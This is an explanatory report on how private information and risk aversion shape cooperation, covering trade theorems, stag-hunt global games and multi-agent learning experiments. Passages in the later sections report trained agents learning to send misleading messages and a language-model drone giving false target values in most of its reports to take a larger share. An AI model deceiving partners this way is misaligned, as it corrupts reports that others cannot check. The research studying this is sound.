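Getting traders to report honestly can require an outside subsidy. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are both equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A mediator could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. A trader's report would then affect whether the sale happens but not the trader's own price, so lying could only make the trader miss a good trade or enter a bad one. But each trader would receive the whole gain from the sale, so together they would receive twice what the sale creates, and an outsider would have to make up the difference. The average subsidy would be 1/6, equal to the average total gain from efficient trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no efficient procedure can work with a smaller average subsidy.

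Without a subsidy, buyers offer less than their value and sellers ask for more than their cost. In a procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, the buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A buyer with a value of 0.6, facing a seller that names its true cost, earns 0.09 on average by bidding 0.6 and 0.12 by bidding 0.4. The lower bid loses the sales to sellers with costs between 0.4 and 0.6, but those sales would have earned the buyer little, and it pays less in all the others.

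In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though both would gain from trading at 0.5. Trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. This prevents 44% of the beneficial trades but loses only 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure satisfying their conditions achieves higher total gains in this example.

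Simpler procedures can do nearly as well. If an outsider fixes the price at 1/2 and the traders can only accept or refuse, neither can gain by lying, and they achieve 75% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that private information destroys at most half of the gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

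The theorem also requires the seller's cost and the buyer's value to vary continuously. Suppose the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, with even odds for each. The only beneficial trade is between a seller whose cost is 1 and a buyer whose value is 3. A fixed price of 2 achieves it every time and gives neither side a reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that full efficiency becomes impossible again if the cost could fall anywhere from 1 to 4 and the value anywhere from 0 to 3, however small the chance of the amounts in between.

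### A stag hunt with private signals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that information asymmetries can cause failures both when agents disagree, as a buyer and a seller do about the price, and when they want the same outcome, as two stag hunters do. In the stag hunt, very small differences in what the agents know can be enough to cause failure.

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, define a global game as one in which chance picks the payoffs and each player sees them with some noise. The running example becomes a global game if the payoffs stay at 4 for hunting together and 0 for hunting alone, but the foraging payoff is an unknown amount t. Every value of t is equally likely within a range that extends below 0 and above 4. Each hunter observes t plus a small error of its own, perhaps by counting nearby hares.

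If both hunters knew t exactly and knew that the other knew it, joint hunting and joint foraging would both be equilibria for any t between 0 and 4. With private signals, the only equilibrium is for agents to hunt if their signal is below 2 and forage if it is above 2. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proves this step by step, starting from the extreme signals.

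A hunter with a signal above 4 forages whatever it expects its partner to do. If a hunter's signal is exactly 4, its partner's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower. The partner forages if its signal is higher, so it hunts at most half the time. That makes hunting worth at most 2, while foraging is worth 4, so the hunter forages. A hunter with a signal slightly below 4 does too. Both agents can work this out, so the same argument applies from the new, lower cutoff.

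If the errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the first three steps lower the cutoff to 3.85, 3.73 and 3.62. The steps get smaller and the cutoff approaches 2. The same reasoning also works upwards from 0. A hunter with a signal under 0 always hunts, so a hunter with a signal of 0 can expect its partner to hunt at least half the time. The cutoff below which hunters always hunt therefore rises towards 2.

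The two cutoffs meet at 2 because a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff always believes its partner has a one-half chance of hunting. Hunting is then worth 2, so the player is indifferent only if foraging is also worth 2. This holds however small the errors are, because the partner's signal is still equally likely to fall on either side of the cutoff. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe this as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences.

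Joint hunting is the socially desirable outcome for every t up to 4, but the hunters miss it whenever t is between 2 and 4, which includes the running game's foraging payoff of 3. Two hunters with signals near 3 both know that hunting together would be better, and both know that the other knows it. But each must allow for a partner who worries that the other will forage, and for that worry to rest on a further worry, and so on up to a hunter with a signal above 4. In the easier version, where foraging pays 1, private signals help because they rule out joint foraging. More generally, van Damme and Carlsson prove that in games with two players and two actions, players have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

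Larger groups stop hunting at lower foraging payoffs. At the cutoff, a player considers every number of other hunters equally likely, so if the hunt needs all n agents, they stop once the payoff from foraging exceeds 4/n. This cutoff is 1.33 for three hunters and 0.40 for ten. Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance gives 1.53 for three hunters, so the cutoff matches risk dominance exactly only for two players.

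Private information undermines cooperation here because it concerns something the hunters share. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each find their own hares independently. Suppose each hunter has a 5% chance of finding an exceptional hare worth more than 4, and foraging otherwise pays 3. A hunter without such a hare knows nothing about its partner's luck but can expect the partner to hunt 95% of the time. Hunting is then worth 3.8, more than the 3 from foraging, so joint hunting remains an equilibrium for hunters without exceptional hares.

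In an experiment by Szkup and Trevino, participants moved towards the efficient cutoff as their signals became more precise, rather than towards the risk-dominant cutoff that the theory predicts.

Learning agents could reach the cutoff of 2 without reasoning about each other's beliefs. Suppose two learners both hunt on signals below 3.5. A learner with a signal just under 3.5 finds its partner hunting only about half the time, so hunting pays about 2 and it learns to forage there. Its partner then finds hunting unreliable at slightly lower signals, and the cutoff gradually falls. This is an inference from the proof, not an experimental result. It suggests that the size of the errors would affect learners, even though it doesn't affect the theorem's conclusion. The cutoff takes about eleven steps to fall from 4 to below 3 with errors of up to 0.1, and about a hundred with errors of up to 0.01,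 so learners with very precise signals might go on hunting for a long time.

### Cautious hunters with private signals

Without private information, joint hunting remains an equilibrium for risk-averse agents because each can be sure that the other will hunt. Private signals remove that certainty, and the marginal hunter always faces even odds that the other will hunt. Its attitude to risk therefore directly determines where hunting stops.

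With very small errors in the signals, the cutoff equals the value the hunter places on an even chance of 4 or 0. Under entropic risk, the cutoff is about 1.13 at a risk-aversion level of 0.5 and 0.67 at a level of 1. Risk-neutral hunters cooperate in half of the range of foraging payoffs from 0 to 4, while hunters with a level of 1 cooperate in about a sixth of it. Under CVaR with the worst 20% of outcomes, the cutoff is 0, so agents would never hunt if foraging paid anything.

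These cutoffs are illustrations, but published theory supports the pattern. *Risk and wealth in a model of self-fulfilling currency attacks* (Guimaraes and Morris, 2007) studies speculators who bet against a currency that a government is trying to hold at a fixed rate. The fixed rate collapses if the total bet exceeds some limit, so a bet pays off only if enough others bet too. Risk aversion has no effect on which equilibria exist if everyone knows the limit, but it has a large effect if each speculator sees the limit with private noise.

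Guimaraes and Morris calculate how often speculators attack when an attack's success depends on what they expect. If betting costs little relative to the possible profit, risk-neutral speculators attack almost every time. Speculators with a relative risk aversion above 1 (roughly, more cautious than someone with logarithmic utility) attack less than half the time, and extremely cautious ones almost never do. If everyone also sees a very accurate public signal, multiple equilibria return.

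As in the games without private information, the effect of risk aversion depends on which action is risky. Guimaraes and Morris discuss a model by Goldstein and Pauzner (2004) in which investors who lose money in one country become more cautious and pull out of another, which spreads the crisis. In that model, staying invested is the risky choice. If investors can also bet against the second country's currency, attacking becomes risky too, and the same losses can make a crisis there less likely.

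*Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) offers another way to understand these results. It shows that, for a class of risk measures that includes CVaR, risk-averse players with private information can be treated as risk-neutral players with different beliefs. Suppose a hunter values hunting by averaging the worst 80% of outcomes, and its partner hunts half the time. Failed hunts make up 50 of those 80 percentage points, so hunting is worth 1.5. A risk-neutral hunter would value it the same if it thought its partner hunted only 37.5% of the time.

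Liu also points out that a risk-averse player's best plan can change once it receives its private information, which doesn't happen to a risk-neutral player. For a learning agent, it could therefore matter whether the risk measure covers whole episodes, including the draw of the signal, or only what happens after the signal arrives. Liu notes that researchers have only recently begun to systematically study games with players who don't simply maximise expected utility.

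Agents may also be unsure how reliable their signals are. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) gives an example in which players judge an investment by the worst case consistent with their signal. In the only equilibrium, nobody ever invests.

### Cautious traders

In the sale with a take-it-or-leave-it price, a higher price is a gamble because it makes the sale less likely, so a cautious seller asks for less. If the seller values income at its square root, it maximises (1 − p)√p, which gives a price of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Two thirds of buyers then accept, and the loss from missed sales falls from a quarter of the possible gains to a ninth. The seller's average income falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22, while the buyer's average gain rises from 0.125 to 0.22.

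To compare this with the stag hunt, suppose the buyer's value and the foraging payoff are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and apply the same entropic measure to both games. The losses are in average payoffs, as a share of what full cooperation would add:

| Entropic level | Foraging payoff at which hunting stops | Gains lost in the stag hunt | Seller's price | Gains lost in the sale |
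|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 2.00 | 25% | 2.00 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 51% | 1.58 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 69% | 1.31 | 11% |

Private information causes the same proportional loss for risk-neutral agents in both games. Risk aversion increases this loss in the stag hunt, where the safer choice is to give up on the partner, and reduces it in the sale, where the safer choice for the seller is to make the buyer a better offer. The figures come from worked examples that assume values are evenly spread, but the direction of each effect follows from which choice is safer.

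Risk aversion can also prevent trade, as in the market for used cars, where the buyers face the uncertainty and their safe choice is not to buy. Akerlof deliberately used linear utility to keep the effects of risk out of his example. Suppose buyers value cars at 2.2 times their quality, enough for every car to sell if the buyers are risk-neutral. With risk aversion at an entropic level of 1, when the price is 2, they value an average car on offer at only about 1.5. They won't pay more than about 0.50, and at that price only the worst quarter of the cars are for sale.

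Risk aversion also makes traders more honest when both have private information. If the seller is honest and the price is set halfway between the two offers, the buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.40 when it is risk-neutral. If its utility is the square root of its gain, it bids 0.51, because it minds losing the sale more than paying a little extra. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) reports a result by Chatterjee and Samuelson that procedures of this kind approach full efficiency as traders become infinitely risk-averse.

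Garratt and Pycia show that Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result depends on assuming that a trader's gains from the item and from money are simply added together. They allow for risk aversion, and for traders who will pay more for the item when they are richer (a wealth effect). Efficient trade is then possible if the traders' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. A later version of the paper (Garratt and Pycia, 2023) adds that sufficiently strong risk aversion or wealth effects also make efficient trade possible, and that realistic levels are enough even when the traders' information differs substantially.

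Their method relies on lotteries. In one example, a trader's payoff is its money, multiplied by 1 plus its private value if it also has the item. Suppose each trader starts with 100, the seller's private value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.2. A coin toss gives one of them the item and all 200. The seller's average payoff is 150, the same as without the toss, and the buyer's rises from 100 to 120. Neither can gain by lying, since the toss doesn't depend on what they report.

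However, "efficient" here means only that no other arrangement would make one trader better off without hurting the other, which is a weaker standard than reaching the highest total payoff. The coin toss is efficient in this sense with an average total of 270, but giving everything to the seller would yield 300. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, the same trader should get the item under both standards, because money is worth the same to both traders. When the standards differ, risk aversion and wealth effects can make efficient agreements possible without making the socially desirable outcome reachable.

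## What experiments show when agents know different things

In experiments, an agent that knows more than its partner usually gets a larger share of the payoff, but the total payoff doesn't always fall. Some of the largest losses occur when all the agents are equally badly informed.

### Ten agents with noisy readings

In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan and colleagues trained ten deep Q-learners, agents that use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, on public goods games. In each of 10,000 training epochs, two of them played 200 rounds with 4 coins each and a multiplication factor f between 0.5 and 3.5. Each agent received its own noisy reading of f, with a standard deviation of 2, and no agent was better informed than another. Negative readings were set to 0.

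The table shows how often agents contributed, averaged over 20 runs. The "best reply" column shows the calculated rate at which an agent would contribute if it used each noisy reading to maximize its own payoff.

| True f | Exact readings | Noisy readings | Best reply to noisy readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 77% |

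The drop at f = 3.5 is a clear loss, because contributing is best there for both the agent and the pair. At those contribution rates, a pair's average total falls from 27.6 to 16 coins a round, out of a possible 28.

The drop at f = 1.5 is harder to interpret. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that knows f should keep its coins. Q-learning without a neural network did learn to keep them, but the neural networks contributed 78% of the time. Orzan and colleagues suggest this happened either because deep Q-learning isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium or because the training games included more cooperative values of f than competitive ones. The noise therefore removed a mistake that had benefited both agents.

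### Why noise makes different games look alike

With noise this large, an agent can learn little about the true game from one reading. The bell curves of readings at f = 0.5 and f = 1.5 overlap by about 80%, so any rule that depends only on the current reading must produce contribution rates within 20 percentage points in the two games. Between f = 1.5 and f = 3.5 the limit is 38 points. An agent using such a rule therefore can't contribute almost always in the cooperative game and almost never in the mixed one.

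Contributing changes an agent's own payoff by 2f − 4 coins, so the agent gains by contributing if f is above 2 on average. Since the training values of f are spread evenly around 2, the best reply is to contribute whenever the agent's reading of f is above 2. At a true f of 3.5, noise pushes the reading below 2 about 23% of the time, which gives the 77% in the table.

Noise alone therefore explains a fall from 98% to 77% at f = 3.5. The rest of the fall, to 40%, comes from how the agents learned. This may be because an agent that has stopped contributing rarely finds out that it should start again. By the end of training, an agent that always intended to keep its coins would contribute through random exploration only about once in 2,000 rounds. Contributing also has a more variable payoff than keeping, so a few games with a low f could be enough to make an agent stop contributing. The agent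 would then look risk-averse even though its objective is to maximize its average payoff. Orzan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The agents also had no memory of earlier readings. If they received a new reading each round, as the paper's description suggests, an agent that averaged all 200 could estimate f to within about 0.14.

### What reputation and imagined partners restore

Orzan and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives each agent a reputation, good or bad, that its partner can see. An agent earns a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation is good or by keeping its coins when its partner's is bad. The other, which they call an intrinsic reward, bases 90% of an agent's reward on how it would do against a copy of itself if its noisy reading of f were exact. If the copy makes the same choice, contributing is better whenever the reading is above 1.

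| True f | Noise only | With reputation | With intrinsic reward | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% |
| 3.5 | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% |

Both remedies bring the rates close to a self-interested agent's best reply, so much of the apparent gain in cooperation could come from correcting the learners' excessive caution. They also raise contributions at f = 0.5, where every contributed coin loses half its value. With the intrinsic reward, a pair's average total in that game falls from about 7.6 coins to 6.8.

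Reputation also brings in some outside information, because the rule that updates reputations uses the true f and leaves them unchanged if f is below 1. Whoever keeps the reputations must therefore know the true value of f, which the agents don't.

In further runs, some of the ten agents were "steering agents", which followed a fixed rule of contributing if the reading was at least 1 and the partner had a good reputation. With nine steering agents and reputation alone, contributions reached 98% at f = 1.5 and 100% at f = 3.5. But they also reached 98% at f = 1, compared with 45% at f = 0.5. Noisy readings can explain a gap of at most ten percentage points between these two games, and steering agents that follow the stated rule would contribute no more than half the time at f = 1. The results with many steering agents are therefore difficult to interpret.

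### When noise raises cooperation

The same noise can increase contributions in games where well-informed agents would keep their coins. An earlier study, *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023), gives the clearest example. Pairs of agents played single rounds with f equal to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. When both agents had noisy readings of f, with a standard deviation of 0.5, contributions rose from 2% to 20% at f = 1.5 and fell from 100% to 76% at f = 2.5. A best reply to those readings would give 16% and 84%, so the agents handled the noise almost as well as they could.

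In one condition of that study, a single agent had readings as noisy as those in the ten-agent experiment. It contributed 80% of the time at f = 3.5, twice the rate of the deep Q-learners, but it used a different learning method and its partner knew f exactly. The comparison supports the view that noise caused only part of the deep Q-learners' fall to 40%.

In a later study, *Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Grossi, Orzan and colleagues gave agents different attitudes to collective reward and found a larger increase in cooperation. Noise raised cooperation in every game for risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents. The games had four players, so contributing paid off individually only when f was above 4. An agent that can't tell the games apart will sometimes contribute by mistake when f is lower, which explains the increase in the low-f games. It doesn't explain the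 increase in games where contributing already paid off, because the same confusion should reduce contributions there. In mixed populations, the agents also contributed fairly often in the competitive game, where contributing loses coins for everyone.

### An informed agent that can mislead

The 2023 study also tested real information asymmetry. One agent knew f exactly, while the other had a reading with a standard deviation of 2. In some runs, the informed agent could send a message before both agents chose. The messages were symbols with no set meaning, so the agents had to learn how to use them.

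| True f | Uncertain agent, no messages | Uncertain agent, messages | Informed agent, no messages | Informed agent, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 95% | 0% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 96% | 1% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 97% | 100% | 89% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 97% | 100% | 90% |

With messages, the uncertain agent contributed almost every time, including in the two games where it should have kept its coins. The informed agent mostly kept its coins in those games. Orzan and colleagues call this deception, and found that the informed agent's messages didn't match its actions. *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports the same conclusion.

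The informed agent has a reason to mislead its partner. It receives 2f coins whenever its partner contributes 4, so it gains from the contribution in every game and always prefers to send whichever message leads its partner to contribute.

At the rates in the table, messages raise the informed agent's average payoff from 7.5 coins to 8.7 and lower the uncertain agent's from 7.5 to 6.9. The pair's total rises slightly, from 15.0 to 15.5, out of a possible 17. On average, deception therefore moves the pair closer to the socially desirable outcome but leaves the uncertain agent worse off. The exception is f = 0.5, where the pair's total falls from 7.7 coins to 5.9.

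The uncertain agent would have done better to ignore the messages and rely on its own reading. It may have kept listening because Orzan and colleagues added a training term that rewarded agents for changing their behaviour in response to messages, a common way to get communication started. An agent trained only on its payoff might learn to stop listening. Being misled also did little to lower the agent's payoff in this experiment, because the four values of f were chosen so that always contributing and always keeping have the same average payoff.

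Orzan and colleagues also gave some uncertain agents a statistical model of their past readings, which estimated how likely each value of f was. In pairs with messages, the model offered some protection, reducing the uncertain agent's contributions at f = 0.5 from 95% to 47%. But in groups of three, with one informed agent and two uncertain ones, it raised the uncertain agents' contributions at f = 0.5 from 54% to 77%.

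Messages were more useful when both agents were uncertain. When the agents' readings had a standard deviation of 0.5, messages raised contributions at f = 1.5 from 20% to 54%, or to 65% for agents that also used the statistical model. Neither agent had an information advantage to exploit, and the messages were more consistent with the senders' actions.

Adding messages could also disrupt learning. When three agents all knew f exactly, messages cut contributions at f = 3.5 from 95% to 33%, even though contributing was the best choice for every agent. Some of the changes in the other conditions may therefore have occurred because messages made training harder, rather than because of what the agents communicated.

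### One agent that sees the other's move

An information advantage can also make learning more stable. In *On Information Asymmetry in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tampubolon, Ceribasic and Boche (2020) study two Q-learners in a Markov game. One agent sees the other's action before choosing its own, while the second learns as if it were alone. The paper proves that both agents' learning converges, which isn't guaranteed for two independent Q-learners, and that the resulting policies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

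In the running game, letting one agent (the follower) see the move of its partner (the leader) could help them cooperate. The follower earns most by matching the leader's choice, so it learns to copy the leader and faces no strategic uncertainty.

The leader can learn to hunt without knowing that the follower is watching. Early in training, while the follower still acts at random, the leader switches to foraging, where two independent learners would usually get stuck. But once the follower has learned to copy, the leader's occasional exploratory hunts succeed, and they do so often enough for the leader to learn to hunt if the follower explores at the common rate of 0.1.

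Whether the leader learns to hunt depends on how much the follower explores. Tampubolon and colleagues show that the leader learns the best reply to the follower's behaviour during training, including its random actions. If the follower explores more than half the time, the leader learns to forage, even though the trained follower would always hunt if the leader did.

In a prisoner's dilemma, learning settles down too, but at mutual defection, because seeing the leader's move gives the follower no reason to cooperate.

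### A supplier that knows the buyer's position

Language models can have information advantages without any training on the game. In one experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a supplier and a purchaser negotiated a price for up to ten rounds. The supplier knew its production cost, and the purchaser knew the most it could pay. These amounts were $40 and $120 in one set of runs and $70 and $150 in the other, so a deal was always worth $80 to the pair.

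The supplier had one of four levels of information about the purchaser:

- **Control:** nothing extra.
- **Weak:** a hint that the purchaser might need the product urgently.
- **Moderate:** certain knowledge that the need was urgent and that the purchaser had no other supplier.
- **High:** all of this, plus the most the purchaser could pay.

The supplier took its largest share of the $80 at the high level, 56% in the first set and 68% in the second. Those shares correspond to prices of about $85 and $124. The purchaser gets less as a result, but the pair's total is the same at any agreed price and falls only if negotiations fail.

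Huang and colleagues report that agreement fell to nearly zero at the moderate level in the second set. They ran each condition only three times, and they note that they can't match their records of agreements and failures to the four levels in each set. There is therefore no reliable failure rate for each level, and the drop is a single suggestive result.

Failures peak in the middle plausibly because a supplier that knows the purchaser is desperate has a reason to hold out for a high price, but may ask for too much if it doesn't know the purchaser's limit. A supplier that knows the limit can stay just below it. Similarly, in the take-it-or-leave-it sale in the previous section, a seller that knew each buyer's value would never lose a sale. However, agreement did not collapse in the same way at the moderate level in the first set.

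Weak information slightly lowered the supplier's share in one set and raised it in the other, which could easily be chance with so few runs.

### A drone that misreports its map

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, two language models controlled drones exploring a grid. One saw the value of every target and reported the values to the other, which chose its target first. Both had instructions to put the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight runs, the informed drone gave a false value in 72 of 128 reports, or 56%, with at least one false value in every run.

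The false reports usually swapped a value of 2 with a value of 1. In the run the paper prints in full, the second drone chose a target worth 1 in each of the four rounds, leaving the informed drone the target worth 2. The team earned 3 points a round, the maximum. Honest reports would have given the same total, with the shares reversed.

That run is consistent with the instructions, because the informed drone improved its own score without lowering the team's. But the second drone could not check the reports. If the informed drone had made a mistake or had a stronger reason to put itself first, it could have sent its partner to a hazard worth −1.

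### Seeing what everyone else did

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how much agents could see of one another's past actions. Groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight language model, played six games for 20 rounds each. At one extreme, an agent saw only its own history and a summary of the group's last result. At the other, it also saw the past actions of all nine other agents. Information was equal at both extremes, so comparing them tests the effect of shared uncertainty about other agents' behaviour. Asymmetry arises only in the settings between them.

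More observation hurt most in a public goods game where each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round and f was 5. The group's total payoff, with later rounds counting for less, fell from 9,299 with no observation to 5,514 with full observation. This corresponds to average contributions falling from about 66% of tokens to 29%.

The summary already gave the total contributed, so the only extra information was who had given what. Ilami and Heydari attribute the fall to imitation, with agents lowering their own contributions after seeing low ones. Their records of individual choices show that agents in this game did tend to move towards what they had observed. In principle, imitation could also spread high contributions, so the result may be different for other models.

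Observation also lowered payoffs in a game where going to a bar pays well only if fewer than seven of the ten agents go. With full observation, the group earned about as much as it would have if everyone had stayed at home. In a threshold public goods game, where the group had to contribute 800 tokens in total before receiving anything, observation lowered the payoff from 3,628 to 2,793.

More information helped when the agents' interests were better aligned. In a game where agents had to make their guesses add up to a hidden number, the average error fell from about 67 to 44. In another, each agent could take a safe reward of 10 or give up 8 to try an option worth 24 to every agent. The group earned 99% of the maximum with full observation and 89% when agents had to discover the option's value themselves.

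The stag hunt showed no clear trend. An agent earned 12 by choosing hare, or 20 by choosing stag if all ten agents did so. To choose stag, a risk-neutral agent would need to be at least 60% sure that all nine others would too, which means about 94% sure of each one if they choose independently. Yet the groups earned 81% of the maximum without observation. The prompt may have helped by telling agents that they would all earn far more by coordinating on stag. A test of mistrust would need a more neutral prompt.

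Ilami and Heydari also compared four ways of arranging the same 40 observation links. The arrangement mattered in the three games where more observation had hurt. Two tight clusters with little contact between them did worst, with a group payoff 13–33% lower than the best arrangement's. A hub network, the most unequal of the four because a few agents had many more links than the rest, did best in all three games, although its lead over the others was less clear than the clusters' disadvantage.

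## What happens in larger and longer games

The running example is a game in which two agents each make one decision. With more agents or more decisions, there are more chances for someone to stop cooperating, so each agent needs to trust the others more.

### More partners and more steps

Suppose several agents hunt together, the stag pays each of them 4 only if all of them take part, and foraging still pays 3. The threshold of 0.75 now applies to the chance that everybody else hunts. If the partners choose independently, each partner in a group of n must hunt with a probability of at least

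0.75^(1/(n − 1)),

which is about 0.93 for five agents and 0.97 for ten. Risk aversion pushes the figures higher:

| Agents, all needed | Risk-neutral | Entropic level 0.5 | Entropic level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.898 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.931 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.969 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

Two agents with an entropic level of 1 need about as much trust in each other as ten risk-neutral agents do.

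Learners rarely start out this trusting. If each agent starts with a single belief about all its partners, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, all five members of a risk-neutral group start above the threshold about one time in 620,000, compared with one in 16 for a pair. Exploration also does more damage in larger groups. The exploration rate at which hunting stops being worthwhile falls from 0.5 for a pair to 0.14 for five agents and 0.06 for ten, so the common default of 0.1 is enough to keep ten agents foraging.

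David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century, in a passage that *Escaping the State of Nature* quotes. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each can see that the whole project fails without him, but that a thousand people could hardly do the same. In the running game with a thousand hunters, each hunter would need partners who were 99.97% reliable.

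These figures assume that the partners act independently and that the hunt needs everyone. If the partners always act alike, perhaps because they are copies of one policy reacting to the same observation, 75% confidence is enough in a group of any size. If a hunt by five agents succeeds with any four of them, each partner needs to hunt only 76% of the time, and if three are enough, 54%. The number of absences a hunt can tolerate therefore matters more than the size of the group. Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt needed all ten agents, and the language models playing it still did fairly well, but they were copies of one model and so may have tended to act alike.

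Longer hunts raise the threshold in the same way. If a hunt takes ten steps and the partner might turn back at any of them, the partner must keep going with probability 0.97 at each step. With five agents and ten steps, the required probability is 0.993.

However, agents in a longer game can watch each other. If a hunter sees its partner turn back while there is still time to forage for a payoff of 2, it loses only 1 when cooperation fails, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.50. A longer game can therefore be easier or harder than the running game, depending partly on how soon a hunter can tell that its partner has given up.

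### A reward that includes the partner's

Peysakhovich and Lerer's 2017 paper was an early attempt to study stag hunts in larger and longer games. They wanted to know whether changing the reward of a single agent could help a group cooperate. A prosocial agent, in their terms, maximises

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward,

where α is the level of prosociality. An agent with α at 0 is selfish, and one with α at 0.5 weighs both rewards equally.

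If both agents in the running game weigh rewards equally, hunting together is worth 4 to each and foraging together is worth 3. When only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the forager gets 3, which both of them now value at 1.5. Hunting is better when

4p + 1.5(1 − p) ≥ 1.5p + 3(1 − p),

so the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.375. This is also the point at which hunting starts to raise the pair's expected total, since an equal weighting makes each agent maximise half that total.

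In the notation for generalized stag hunts, the threshold is

[(m − g) − α(c − g)] / [(h − c) + (m − g)].

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either agent's prosociality. They also prove that if even one agent is prosocial enough, joint hunting is the only stable outcome that learning can reach from beliefs strictly between 0 and 1. That agent hunts regardless of what it expects its partner to do, so its partner learns to hunt too. The result extends to games with more than two actions if every pair of actions forms a generalized stag hunt.

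The level that guarantees this is (m − g)/(c − g). If foraging gives the same reward whatever the partner does, m equals c and the level is 1, so the agent would have to ignore its own reward entirely. So in the running example, equal weighting makes joint hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The size of the improvement depends on how the agents learn. In the running game, about one in twelve selfish pairs of counting learners ends up hunting. This rises to roughly 30% when one agent has an equal weighting, and to more than three quarters when both do.

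Prosociality also has drawbacks. In Skyrms's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent that weighs both players' rewards equally always cooperates, so a selfish partner can exploit it and leave it with 1 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that a partner that isn't learning may never respond to the agent's efforts. Including other agents' rewards can also make an agent's own reward noisier, which slows learning.

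### Pairs, networks and the weakest link

Peysakhovich and Lerer's first experiment is a two-agent matrix game in which joint hunting yields 2, foraging yields 1, and the payoff from hunting alone varies. Foraging is risk-dominant whenever hunting alone yields less than 0. They trained each pair by policy gradient for 400 rounds, averaged its behaviour over the last 50, and repeated this 300 times per setting.

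Selfish pairs did poorly, and how often they ended up hunting together depended on the penalty for hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither change guaranteed success. A single prosocial agent therefore helped more than expected from the results for counting learners.

Five agents then played on a network. Each agent picks one action per round and plays it against all its neighbours. For hunting to be worthwhile, a large enough share of those neighbours must also hunt, but not all of them. In a star network, where four outer agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt. In a complete network, where every agent is connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect.

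The thresholds explain the difference. Suppose hunting alone has a payoff of −2, so the threshold is 0.75 for a selfish agent and 0.375 for an equally weighted one. While the outer agents act at random, half of them hunt on average, which is enough for a prosocial centre to prefer hunting. Once the centre hunts reliably, each outer agent sees its only neighbour hunting and has good reason to hunt too, provided it hasn't already given up hunting. In the complete network, a selfish agent with one reliable neighbour and three random ones sees only 62.5% of its neighbours hunting on average, so it still prefers to forage.

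Cooperation was hardest in the weakest-link game. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives

A × (lowest effort in the group) − its own effort.

When the multiplier A is above 1, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the highest level gives the highest payoff. Groups coordinated poorly even when A was high and all the agents were prosocial.

Random early play pushes the agents towards low effort. A selfish agent benefits from raising its effort by one level only if the chance that all four others will match it is at least 1/A. In this experiment, a prosocial agent combines its own reward with the group's average, which lowers the threshold to 0.6/A with equal weights. If A is 5, the thresholds are 20% and 12%. Four agents choosing at random all reach at least level 1 about 48% of the time, level 2 just under 20% of the time, and level 3 about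 6% of the time. A selfish agent's best reply is therefore level 1, and a prosocial agent's is level 2. If everyone stays at level 2, each gets 8 instead of the 20 they would get at level 5, but no agent can gain by raising its effort alone.

### Four games with many moves

Peysakhovich and Lerer next tested whether the same pattern appears when a policy consists of many moves. In three of their games, two agents can move up, down, left or right on a 5×5 grid. The agents learn by policy gradient, using neural networks that take an image of the board as input.

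In the Markov Stag Hunt, the board has a stag and two plants. An agent gets 1 point for moving onto a plant, which then reappears elsewhere. If both agents step onto the stag at the same time, each gets 5 points, but an agent that steps onto it alone loses g points. The stag moves towards the closer agent, though an agent that keeps moving away can always escape.

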